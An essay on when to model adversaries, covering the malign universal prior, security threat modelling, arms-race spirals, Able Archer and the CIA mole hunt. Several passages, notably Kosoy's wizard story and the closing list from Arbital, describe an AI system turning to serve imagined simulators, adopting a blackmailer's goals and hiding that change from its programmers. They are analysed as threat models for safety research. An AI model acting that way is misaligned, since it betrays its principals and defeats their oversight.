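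However, schemers could use general reasoning about what predictors tend to trust, just as someone can influence a committee without building a replica of it. Xu also cites Evan Hubinger's argument that a preference for fast programs may not help, because a program can be fast overall while searching for and running other programs that do not share this preference.

Matolcsi replies that the machine in the story doesn't need to run Solomonoff induction. It only makes reasonable guesses about who might be simulating it, and the simulators could live in a universe much like ours. This answers the objection, but the conclusion then depends on the machine's guesses about alien motives instead of on a theorem.

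In a review of Xu's post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy illustrates why such guesses are persuasive. You wake without memories in a chalk circle. Seven wizards have summoned you to save their world and call you the Holy One, and you want to help whoever summoned you. You learn the world's laws, which are simple and give you no reason to suspect a simulation. But you want to explain why you are the Holy One and not a milkmaid or a patch of seawater. The simulation hypothesis explains this very well, because simulators would simulate the Holy One's point of view if they were interested in important decisions. You conclude that the simulators summoned you, and begin to work for them instead of the wizards.

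Kosoy thinks this could happen to any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations, knows enough to guess what other civilizations are like, and judges hypotheses by how well they predict its own observations. A milkmaid in the same world would find the argument much weaker, because simulators have no special interest in milkmaids. One commenter could not imagine being more than 95% sure of any argument of this kind, however convincing its steps, because one could always doubt whether this whole way of thinking was right, though an AI system might not have that doubt.

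It might help to have the system stop and consult people whenever its leading hypotheses recommend different actions. But if it stopped for every small disagreement, it would never do anything. If it instead ignored hypotheses with less than a billionth of the weight, the true one would have to be within about 30 bits of the malign one to trigger a consultation.

### Wyeth's partial change of mind

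Wyeth used to reject the malign prior argument, reasoning that if the universal prior is the right way to form beliefs, and it gives a high probability to a simulation with meddling simulators, then people should take that possibility seriously too, and it does not count as an attack. Wyeth's mind changed because a Solomonoff predictor doesn't expect to be running on a computer. It treats the world as an external source of data. Its prior allows the data to come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so it is surprised to find that they come from a robot's sensor. People should not be surprised by this, because they know that anything that makes predictions about the universe must be part of it.

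Wyeth compares two universes. Predictoria contains the people who use the predictor, and Adversaria contains a civilization that simulates them. A program that predicts Predictoria's data directly must describe Predictoria's physics and then point to one particular sensor. A program that predicts the data through Adversaria's simulation must also describe Adversaria's physics, but it needs fewer bits to point to the sensor because the civilization there cares only about places where someone makes decisions. The argument works if this saves more bits than describing Adversaria requires. Wyeth is not sure that it does, but no longer thinks the argument has an obvious logical flaw.

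Many other conditions must also hold. Adversaria's physics must be simple, and life must evolve there rather than be written into the program. Life must evolve fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. Adversaria's inhabitants must care a lot about influencing other universes, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rival civilizations that they can hardly reason about. Predictoria must be computable, and preferably simple, or Adversaria will need far more simulations to include it. The people or machines in Predictoria must be able to reason about Adversaria, although its physics may be far beyond what they can compute.

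Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. Even if Adversaria met all these demands, it would have no great advantage at the start and would lose weight over time. Wyeth compares the argument to telling people that they were very unlikely to be thinking beings rather than rocks, so a thinking being who takes a personal interest in them must have created the universe, and they had better do what he wants. Xu and Matolcsi also doubt that the problem matters much for real systems in the near future. Kosoy is more worried because she thinks the problem would come from how a powerful system reasons about its observations, not from anything peculiar to Solomonoff induction.

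### The prior or the decision theory

People who accept that such an agent would go wrong disagree about why. A commenter on Wyeth's post blames the agent's decision theory. The commenter argues that simulators, like blackmailers, have no reason to target an agent that would ignore them, so an agent that would ignore them can be confident that it is not in one of their simulations. The commenter expects agents that follow CDT or EDT to be vulnerable.

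Another commenter replies that an agent cannot choose anything until it has beliefs about its situation, and it gets those beliefs from its prior. The agent would experience a malign hypothesis as one of its own beliefs, for example that most of its available actions will lead to disaster, and not as an attack. If it suspected that its beliefs were misleading it, that suspicion would also come from its prior.

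The second commenter is right about the order of events. The victim of mechanical blackmail is told how the blackmailer makes her forecast, but an agent with a malign prior has to work out for itself what kind of problem it is in. A policy of ignoring simulators protects the agent only if it recognises which of its beliefs are about simulators, and only if the simulators respond to its policy. Matolcsi's machine cannot use this defence, because it was built to report what it expects to see, not to pursue a goal, and so has nothing to gain by ignoring simulators.

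An agent with goals is less vulnerable to malign hypotheses. A commenter on Xu's post suggests that it should choose acts by their expected effect on what it values, and use Solomonoff induction only to learn how its choices are connected with those effects. Malign hypotheses might still dominate its forecasts of what it will see next, but they would not dominate its choices, because little that it values would be at stake in the simulations. Matolcsi similarly advises weighting probabilities by importance.

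Such an agent has to know what is important before it looks at the evidence. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers giving more weight to predictors whose decisions affect a large or habitable part of the universe. If the measure of importance is wrong, aliens can exploit the error by giving their imitation Earths access to a region of space that ranks highly on the measure but is worth very little. The agent would then protect that region at the expense of its own world.

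## Threat modelling and its excesses in computer security

Security engineers begin with threat modelling, in which they list what they have to protect, who might attack it and how, and which defences are worth their cost. *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* (2025), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes it as the way experts avoid irrelevant risks and undue costs. Threat modelling is therefore meant to limit an adversary model as well as supply one, and much of the argument in computer security is about why the limit so often fails.

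### A shop with $2,000 to spend

Suppose the shopkeeper starts selling online and can spend $2,000 a year on security. He first lists his assets, which are his customers' records and the account that receives their payments. Then he lists possible attackers and what each wants and can do. Criminals who buy stolen passwords in bulk can try them on thousands of shops at almost no cost. A foreign intelligence agency could probably get into any small company's computers but has little reason to bother. Next he works out what each defence would cost and how much it would help. Finally, he checks the result, perhaps by paying someone to try to break in, because a real attacker may use a method he did not consider.

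The figures below are invented, but the method is standard.

| | Password thieves | Intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful attack each year | 20% | 0.01% |
| Loss if it succeeds | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Defence | Second login step | Isolated computers and monitoring |
| Cost of the defence per year | $800 | $2,000 |
| Chance of a successful attack with the defence | 4% | 0.005% |
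| Expected loss averted per year | $3,200 | $50 |
| Loss averted per dollar spent | $4.00 | $0.025 |

The defender cannot afford to guard against both the agency and the thieves. The agency could do fifty times as much damage, but a dollar spent guarding against the thieves prevents 160 times as much expected loss as a dollar spent guarding against the agency. Without a limited budget, he might never make this comparison. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Security Control Selection* (2024) points out that if money and time were unlimited, the best choice would be to use every available control, the field's word for a defence.

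The probabilities are guesses, and Martijn Dekker, a professor in Amsterdam and head of information security at the bank ABN AMRO, argues in *Uncertainty in security* (2025) that people in his field often know too little even to guess. Rough estimates can still settle a question when they are far from the break-even point. The isolated computers would pay for themselves only if the chance of an attack by the agency were at least 1 in 250, which is 40 times the shopkeeper's estimate. For a journalist who investigates governments, the chance might well be that high.

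Pascal's mugger could reverse such a ranking by naming a larger loss. A shop is safer from this trick because it can't lose much more than it is worth.

### Why defences accumulate

Even a careful list of defences tends to grow. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a logical reason for this in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). His argument concerns claims that a defence is necessary, such as "if your password has fewer than eight characters, you are not secure".

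1. A system is secure if it will never suffer a bad outcome, such as a break-in.
2. A system that has never suffered one may still suffer one tomorrow, so nobody can observe that a system is secure.
3. To refute the claim that a defence is necessary, someone would have to find a secure system that lacks it.
4. Therefore, no observation can refute the claim.

If a defence is necessary for security, every secure system has it, so a counterexample would be a secure system without it. But people can only observe that a system is insecure, when somebody breaks into it. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. This is not a counterexample, because someone could guess the password next week.

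The claim that a defence is sufficient, X ⊆ Y, is easier to test, because one successful attack on a system with the defence refutes it. A new attack can therefore show that existing defences are not enough, and people may add a defence merely because they have imagined an attack, but nothing that happens can show that a defence was unnecessary. People also tend to confuse the claim that a defence is sufficient with the claim that it is necessary. Steel shutters may keep burglars out, but that does not mean burglars will get into every shop without them.

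A more modest claim is that a defence improves security, which one could test by comparing people who use it with people who do not. Herley notes that if both groups fare equally well, there are three respectable ways to explain the result away. The defence may protect against something that has not happened yet, as lifeboats make no difference until a ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. Or the attack may be too rare for the comparison to detect. If it hits one user in a million each year, a fair test would need millions of users and several years. Any of these explanations may be right, but someone who always accepts one of them will never conclude that a defence is useless.

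Herley proposes stating beforehand the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. The shopkeeper might predict that, among customers whose passwords are already in criminal hands, those who use a second login step will lose fewer accounts over the next year than those who don't. If they lose just as many, he can drop the second step. A condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because someone can always say that the attackers so far were not motivated enough.

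The argument is valid, but it depends on defining security as permanent safety. A claim that a shop without a certain defence will suffer a break-in within a year can turn out to be false. People can also drop a defence without first refuting the case for it. The shopkeeper does without isolated computers because the money does more good elsewhere, and he doesn't have to prove that no spy will come.

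In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Herley and van Oorschot acknowledge that people can disagree about what counts as refuting a theory. They recommend judging a model by how accurate its predictions are, not by how reasonable its assumptions look. For example, astronomers can predict the planets' orbits well while treating the sun as a single point. A model of an attacker may be realistic and still predict nothing.

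### What the extra defences cost

Unnecessary defences accumulate most easily where nobody counts the effort they require, as with passwords. Standard advice is to make every password random, strong and unique. Suppose someone with 100 accounts gives each a random 40-bit password, where a bit is the information in one coin toss. Each password is about as hard to guess as eight or nine random letters. Remembering them all means memorising 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits. The owner must also remember which password belongs to which account. There are 100! (100 × 99 × 98 × … × 1) ways to match them, which adds log₂(100!), or a little over 524 bits. Herley compares the total of about 4,524 bits to memorising 1,361 digits of pi in his slides, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*.

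Using a different password for each account is sufficient to stop a thief who steals one password from using it elsewhere. Herley complains that people treat sufficient measures like this as necessary, and so end up demanding the impossible. A password manager, which stores the passwords, makes it practical to have a different one for each account, but anyone who breaks into it gets them all.

Some security rules persist after the reasons for them no longer apply. Herley quotes the computer scientist Eugene Spafford on the rule that people should change their passwords every few months. As far as Spafford could discover, it came from a rough calculation by US defence contractors of how long their mainframe would take to try every possible password. The rule had lasted for decades when NIST, the US standards institute, advised organisations in 2017 to stop requiring routine changes.

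Dekker extends Herley's argument to whole organisations. It is easy to persuade managers that a new control makes them safer, but nobody can disprove the claim that removing an old one would make them less safe. Executives who are personally liable for security failures have a further reason to add controls. Dekker calls the resulting decay "cyber senescence". By his count, NIST's cybersecurity framework has grown from 400 controls to about 1,200. He does not explain how he counted, and some of the growth may reflect new kinds of attack.

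He has stronger evidence that defences can themselves cause disasters. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million computers. In November 2025, a bad update to the bot-management system at Cloudflare, an internet company, made services around the world unavailable. These accidents show that security software can be dangerous, but they don't show that organisations have too much of it.

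*Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022) gives a more direct comparison, though only in a computer model. Its software searched for the best combinations of defences for an industrial control system, and the defences already in place were neither secure nor cost-effective by comparison. Such systems run for decades, so their designers could not have known about many of today's weaknesses.

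Figures for the cost of excess security are scarce. *Security: Doing Whatever is Needed... and Not a Thing More!* (2018) cites a report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, that put the average cost of time wasted on inaccurate warnings at $1.27 million a year. Only 19% of alerts were considered reliable, and staff investigated only 4%. The paper could point to no major security mechanism that had been officially switched off in recent years, and it favoured tuning mechanisms down over removing any entirely.

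The Ponemon figures do not include the time that ordinary users spend obeying security rules, which organizations seldom budget for. If a new rule takes each of a company's 1,000 employees half a minute a day, it uses more than 2,000 hours over 250 working days, or about one full-time job.

### The wrong attacker

People also waste money when they defend themselves against the wrong attacker. In the satirical essay *This World of Ours* (2014), James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, compared the threat models in security papers to soap-opera scripts, with villains whose powers are fantastic yet oddly limited. He wrote that real attackers are either the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, or "not-Mossad". He thought that a good password and ignoring dubious emails would probably be enough against anyone but the Mossad. His suggestions against the Mossad included magical amulets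 and moving into a submarine, and he expected them to fail. He complained that researchers were studying how to take over pacemakers remotely when they could have been helping people create passwords they could remember.

The shopkeeper's table supports Mickens. Defending a small shop against an intelligence agency is poor value because the attack is unlikely and the defence would often fail. But Mickens's joke leaves out agencies that watch everybody at once. Schneier notes that even the US National Security Agency (NSA) can single out only a limited number of people. Encryption will not save someone it has singled out, but it does protect against mass surveillance, the main risk for most people. Anyone who assumes that nobody can stop the NSA may therefore give up a defence that works and takes little effort.

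Schneier's *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010) criticises the habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. When a moderator asked a panel of security leaders for their nightmare scenarios, they described attacks on the power grid, the financial system and communications. Schneier wrote that his own was "that people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios". If the shopkeeper reasoned from the worst case, the isolated computers would seem to avert a loss of $500,000 a year, because they halve the agency's chance of success. He would spend his whole budget on them and do nothing to reduce the password thieves' 20% chance.

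Imagining more attacks can inflate people's sense of risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, science fiction writers helped US officials think up new kinds of terrorism. *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* (Schneier, 2009) drew on Magne Jørgensen's research into risk analysis to explain why this might backfire. If the writers come up with 137 risks, people will believe there are more risks than they otherwise would, even if they can see that 137 is absurd. Schneier still thought that such exercises could produce useful ideas. Ignoring every attack below some probability threshold is also unsafe, because small risks add up.

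### Relying on fewer assumptions

A programmer can also use imagination to find weak assumptions. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* describes programmers with "ordinary paranoia", who imagine attacks and try to block each one. Programmers with what Schneier called the security mindset also ask what they are assuming when they call a system safe, and redesign it to assume less.

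A computer might keep its users' passwords in a file. Someone with ordinary paranoia worries that an attacker will read the file and hides it in a protected part of the disk. The next step might be to encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere, then encrypt that key too, and so on up to seven keys in seven places. But an attacker who has found two of the keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and the code that hides one of the keys may even contain the bug that let him in.

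The expert's solution is for the computer to store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse, so a thief who steals the file still has no password to type. When a user logs in, the computer hashes whatever they type and compares the result with the stored hash.

The dialogue also gives the real example of companies that sent emails from a made-up "do not reply" address at a domain they did not own, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever enough employee might have foreseen this attack, but nobody would have needed to if the companies had used only addresses they controlled.

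This approach relies less on modelling the adversary. A programmer who stores only hashes does not have to predict how a thief will reach the file. The approach can also make some defences unnecessary, such as the seven hidden keys. But hashing depends on the assumption that nobody can reverse the hash, and it does little for a user whose password is "password", so the expert still protects the file as a second line of defence. Questioning assumptions can also go on indefinitely, so it needs a limit on time and effort, like any other precaution.

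### Cryptography for a machine nobody has built

The best argument for elaborate threat models is that some imagined attackers turn out to be real, and real attackers change their methods when a defence blocks them. Cryptography provides a recent example.

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for any computer to solve. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have known that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve some of them. Nobody has built one, but NIST has published post-quantum standards, which depend on different problems. There is good reason to switch early, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they become able to, according to an NSA advisory quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). If messages must stay secret for ten years and an organisation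 needs five years to switch, it has to start at least fifteen years before anyone can break the old encryption.

On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. The post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, were unaffected. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

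Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed a new and valid discovery, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, said organisations could not excuse delay by arguing that quantum computers "may never turn up". About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

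Whitehouse would not say whether an attack would require a quantum computer. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai quotes, infers that it would not. If so, people who prepared for a quantum computer also protected themselves against an attack they had not imagined, because they had stopped relying on a doubtful assumption. Extra safeguards around the old algorithms would not have helped in the same way.

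The new standards depend on assumptions too. Two of the main ones use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published quantum algorithms that solve certain lattice problems faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the gain appears only for lattices far larger than those in the standards, so there is no practical attack. But Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Otto concludes that organisations should be ready to replace any algorithm quickly and should not rely on a single one.

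One fear that came true does not justify all the others, because people remember the imagined attacks that turned out to be possible and keep no list of the rest. Cryptographers also claim that an algorithm is sufficient to keep a message secret, which a successful attack would refute. This gives them an advantage over people who write password rules. As the joint statement notes, systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. When an algorithm fails, its users can replace it, so the number of defences need not grow.

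### Signs of an excessive model

A useful adversary model sets limits on the attacker. The shopkeeper's password thieves have a motive and a method, and they will move on if his shop becomes too much trouble. A model becomes excessive when the attacker gains a new power whenever someone proposes a defence, because then no amount of spending is enough.

People with a useful threat model can say what would change their minds, and sometimes they decide to do less. After Anthropic published its lattice results, Ryan advised people who already used the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change was more likely to expose their data than waiting was. It is a bad sign if years of reviews have only added defences, and a worse one if people treat the absence of attacks as proof of the attacker's skill, as spy-hunters in intelligence services have sometimes done.

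An assessment of a defence should include the time it takes from everyone affected by it. The defence should also still be useful if the attacker differs somewhat from the one its designer imagined. For example, a hash protects passwords no matter who steals the file or how, while seven hidden keys protect them only if the thief looks in the wrong places.

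## Suspicion that provokes the attack it fears

A state that arms itself may well frighten its neighbour into attacking, because weapons bought for defence usually work for attack too. A shopkeeper who adds a second login step doesn't provoke password thieves in this way.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, analysed this danger as the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both want the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and so on. Either may then fire in self-defence.

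### Two peaceful states

Suppose two states each choose between holding back and attacking. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| | The other holds back | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | −20 |
| Attack | 5 | −10 |

Both do best if neither attacks. If p is the chance that the other will attack, holding back is worth 10 − 30p on average and attacking is worth 5 − 15p. Attacking is better once p exceeds one third.

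Suppose each state sees a 20% chance that its neighbour is hostile and will attack whatever happens. Holding back is then worth 4 and attacking 2, so a peaceful state holds back. But if it also sees a 20% chance that a peaceful neighbour will attack out of fear, its chance of being left alone falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the risk of attack rises to 36%. Holding back is now worth −0.8 and attacking −0.4, so it attacks, although it wants nothing from its neighbour. A neighbour that can follow this reasoning will attack as well.

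The second 20% is the doubtful step. A peaceful opponent that sees only a 20% risk has no reason to attack, so it is not obvious why anyone should fear that it will. Schelling first tried combining a series of such probabilities: that the other side wants to attack, that it thinks you want to, that it thinks you think it wants to, and so on. He gave this up because the theory gave no way to derive the later probabilities from the earlier ones, so someone had to make up each one separately.

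### When fear compounds

Schelling then supposed that both sides know each side's basic risk of attacking unprovoked, and that both calculate correctly. In that case, fear does not build up gradually. If both risks are below the threshold, one third in the example, both sides see that mutual restraint is best and hold back. If either risk is above it, both attack.

A state may therefore be safer if it is visibly unable to launch a surprise attack, since its opponent then has less to fear. It may even gain by paying for its opponent's defences. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

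Fear compounds when it changes how likely people are to attack without deciding to. Suppose a householder and a burglar are both nervous, and each one's chance of firing is 10% plus half the other's chance. Both chances then rise to 20%. If each instead adds nine tenths of the other's chance, both rise to 100%. Schelling found that a government that decides by vote can behave similarly. Its members differ in how much danger would persuade them to vote for war, and the result depends partly on who turns up, so greater danger makes a vote for war more likely but not certain.

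Warning systems have the same effect even when a single, calm person is in charge. A system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid will accept weaker evidence that missiles are on their way, so it is more likely to launch its own by mistake. Its opponent then has reason to accept weaker evidence too. Each change makes sense for the state making it, but together they put both in more danger. Schelling calculated that two equally trustworthy states, if they had to have identical warning systems, would do best with none, provided they still valued peace more than a successful surprise attack. An agreement to keep the systems but make them less sensitive would be hard to enforce, because no inspector can see how much evidence a general will demand.

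### Not knowing what the other side wants

In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Baliga and Sjöström found another way for fear to spread, even between states that calculate perfectly. In their model, each state knows how reluctant it is to arm, but not how reluctant its rival is. A government might be reluctant, for example, because it would rather spend the money on the poor.

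Suppose that a state loses 100 if it falls behind a rival and gains 1 if it gets ahead, and that each state's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90. Only a state with a cost below 1 would arm against a rival that was sure to stay unarmed. The chance that a rival's cost is that low is 1 in 90, which is enough to make any state with a cost below 2.1 arm as a precaution. Its rival has to allow for those states too, so states with costs of up to 3.31 also arm. By the 25th step, every state arms. Unlike in Schelling's series, no state needs to make up a figure for its rival's fear, because each step follows from the one before.

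The spiral can stop partway if some states would stay unarmed whatever their rivals did. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives a formula for this case. If costs range up to 110 instead of 90, only states with costs below 10 arm, which is about 9% of all states. That is still ten times as many as would arm without fear. The spiral cannot start at all if everyone knows what one of the two states wants.

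Talking can help, even though every state wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound friendly. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, each side announces that it is a "hawk" or a "dove" before deciding whether to arm. The most peaceful states say "dove" sincerely, while the most aggressive say it to catch their rivals unprepared. Moderately tough states say "hawk", because they mainly want to know what the other side will do. When two hawks meet, neither arms, since each knows that the most aggressive states pose as doves. When a hawk meets a dove, both arm. When two doves meet, the sincere ones stay unarmed, though occasionally the other is an aggressor that arms. Separating out the moderately tough states breaks the chain in which each state arms because it fears the other will.

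In the example with costs up to 90, this arrangement gives a 58% chance that neither state arms, compared with no chance if they can't talk. If the gain from getting ahead were 0.01 instead of 1, the chance would rise to 93%. Talk is much less useful when striking first brings a large advantage, and it cannot fix a faulty warning system.

A third party can also use talk to start a conflict. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, by Baliga and Sjöström, models an extremist who knows how aggressive the leader of country A is, and who wants A to be aggressive and country B to be peaceful. The extremist makes a public provocation only when A's leader is a moderate who would otherwise choose peace but could be frightened into aggression. B's leader understands this and prepares for a fight, which gives A's leader good reason to do the same. Both leaders would be better off without the extremist,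 even though they know exactly what he wants. This is true even when he stays silent, because B's leader then infers that A's leader is probably not that kind of moderate.

The paper's main example is the attack on India's parliament in December 2001 by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised, and Pakistan's president, who had been trying to suppress such groups, moved his troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. The two leaders might have agreed to ignore the provocation, but neither could have trusted such a proposal, because each would have wanted the other to be peaceful whatever his own plans were.

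### RYaN and Able Archer

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union and its allies began a programme to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. They called it RYaN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Soviet commanders remembered Germany's surprise invasion in 1941, and the United States was about to station missiles in Western Europe that could strike Soviet territory. In *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, Miles lists signs that the KGB, the Soviet security service, planned to watch for, including unusually full government car parks, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums moving their collections.

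Asking people for evidence of an attack can lead them to supply it. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, never believed in the threat. According to the *Editorial Note* on the affair in a State Department volume of historical documents, his station ignored the instructions until it realised that Moscow was serious. It then sent reports that he later thought might have added to the alarm.

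In early November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its staff rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. The script began with a war in Yemen that drew in the superpowers (Miles, 2021, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*). Soviet commanders put fighter-bombers in East Germany on heightened alert and ordered every regiment to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. In December, American intelligence reported that another Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

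Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned of the alert in East Germany on 5 November. His commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces, and Perroots advised waiting. He had not seen the report about nuclear preparations, and he later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had. According to Gordievsky, analysts in Moscow expected a real attack to start from the alert level that NATO was simulating. A real American alert might therefore have looked like confirmation, and Perroots may have prevented that escalation partly because he did not know enough to be alarmed.

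How close the two sides came to war is still in dispute. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was propaganda. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called these judgements overconfident. In its report, which the National Security Archive (2015) got released, the board said that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger".

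Miles disagrees, arguing that the story of a near-war depends mostly on four versions of Gordievsky's recollections. RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and its designers did not settle their list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence said that the central decisions about the programme were still to come. East European archives contain no sign that leaders considered striking first, and Soviet memoirs hardly mention Able Archer.

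Miles makes the more convincing case that war was not close, but the air alert is good evidence that the Soviets were really alarmed. That evidence does not depend on Gordievsky, who knew nothing about the alert. The 1984 analysts reasoned that Moscow would have alerted more than a few air units if it had expected an attack, and other Soviet strategic forces did stay at normal readiness. But, as the board complained, the analysts never specified what precautions they would have expected from a frightened Soviet Union.

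The KGB's archives, which remain closed, may hold more evidence. After a court ruling in 2024, the US State Department reissued its volume without the Able Archer records. The National Security Archive republished them in *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* and says they show that Soviet military leaders genuinely feared they were vulnerable to a pre-emptive strike, which is a weaker claim than that they believed one was coming.

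### The hunt for a mole in the CIA

NATO's exercise alarmed a real opponent, whose precautions then worried an American general. The CIA's hunt for a Soviet spy in its own ranks did great damage without any response from Moscow.

James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974. He had good reason to fear infiltration, since his friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, had turned out to be a Soviet agent. Anatoliy Golitsyn, who defected from the KGB in 1961, convinced Angleton that there was a mole in the agency and that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit this warning. Anyone who later contradicted Golitsyn therefore seemed to confirm what he had said.

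Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, defected in early 1964, a few months after Lee Harvey Oswald assassinated President Kennedy. He said that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. This was convenient for Moscow, and Nosenko had exaggerated his rank and contradicted himself. The CIA's Soviet division, which shared Angleton's suspicions, locked Nosenko up without trial that April. He spent 1,277 days in detention, much of it alone in a specially built cell, and never confessed to being a plant. An internal review cleared him in 1968, and the agency later hired him as a consultant. Angleton denied approving the imprisonment.

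Nosenko had supplied useful information, including leads about hidden microphones in the American embassy in Moscow. His accusers replied that the KGB would give away secrets to make a false defector believable, especially secrets that Golitsyn had already compromised. In a made-up example, an investigator starts with even odds that a defector is genuine. The defector makes three false statements, each twice as likely to come from a plant as from a genuine defector, which makes the odds 8 to 1 that he is a plant. He also provides five good leads, each four times as likely to come from a genuine defector. Together, the leads should shift the odds to 128 to 1 that he is genuine. But if the investigator assumes that the KGB would sacrifice any secret to protect its plant, good leads are equally likely from either kind of defector. The odds then stay at 8 to 1 that he is a plant, and each further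 false statement doubles them.

No observation could disprove the theory of an all-deceiving KGB, just as none could disprove the claim that a security measure is necessary. Golitsyn even claimed that the split between the Soviet Union and China was a hoax, and Angleton took this seriously. Reassurance from Moscow could not have helped either, because Angleton would have expected a deceiver to offer it.

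Angleton's mole hunt put dozens of CIA officers under suspicion and ruined several careers, but it found no one. Congress later let the agency compensate some of the victims. Recruiting Soviet sources became very difficult in the late 1960s, because Angleton's staff were likely to treat any volunteer as a plant. One of his investigators eventually concluded that Angleton must be the mole, since a Soviet agent could hardly have done more to paralyse the agency's work. William Colby, the director who forced Angleton out in December 1974, complained that he could not find a single spy whom Angleton's staff had caught.

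Some of the suspicion was reasonable. The KGB ran elaborate deceptions, and Tennent Bagley, Nosenko's first CIA handler, argued for the rest of his life that Nosenko was a plant. The agency's later distaste for mole hunts also did harm. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985 and betrayed many of the agency's best Soviet sources, several of whom were executed. The CIA and the FBI took nine years to catch him, and some intelligence officers blamed part of the delay on memories of Angleton.

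## Should a bounded agent refuse to model some adversaries?

The CIA suffered first from looking too hard for a mole and then from not looking hard enough. Telling its staff to stop thinking about traitors would only have helped Ames. Advice to stop thinking about an adversary can also mean several things, some much more sensible than others.

### Four policies

Suppose the shopkeeper hears that a gang has begun extorting money from shops nearby. He could follow any of these policies.

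- Exclusion: he never represents the gang at all. He leaves the room when people mention it and, if this works, has no beliefs about it.
- A coarse model: he knows that such gangs exist and that he should call the police if one turns up, but he never works out what this gang might do to him.
- A full model with no weight given to threats: he learns all he can about the gang, but no threat ever makes him more likely to pay.
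- Deference: he passes every demand to someone who understands extortion better, such as a police negotiator, and follows their advice.

People often confuse these policies. In his reply to Roko, Yudkowsky recommended ignoring all acausal blackmail, which means giving it no weight. He also told readers not to think about blackmailers "in sufficient detail", which means keeping the model coarse. Strategic ignorance usually relies on a coarse model too. In Poulsen and Roos's experiment, the players who refused to look at the other side's demand still knew that there was one, and they needed to know this to bargain.

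### Yudkowsky's case for exclusion

Yudkowsky proposed keeping the first advanced AI systems from thinking about distant superintelligences, such as those an alien civilization might have built. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes four dangers of thinking about them.

1. A hostile mind inside the system: to predict a hostile superintelligence, the system might in effect run one, which could then find a way out of the simulation. People would not want such a mind anywhere near them, and the article applies the same rule to one inside their own computer.
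2. Coerced beliefs: the system might decide that it is probably in a simulation and start serving the simulators, as in probable environment hacking.
3. Blackmail: the system might imagine a superintelligence that wants only paperclips, and conclude that it will do something terrible unless the system immediately adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers.
4. Harm to simulated minds: a detailed enough model of an alien civilization might contain beings who can suffer.

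The third example is especially dangerous because of its secrecy. Programmers can stop a system that starts giving away money, but they have no reason to stop one if they don't know that its goals have changed.

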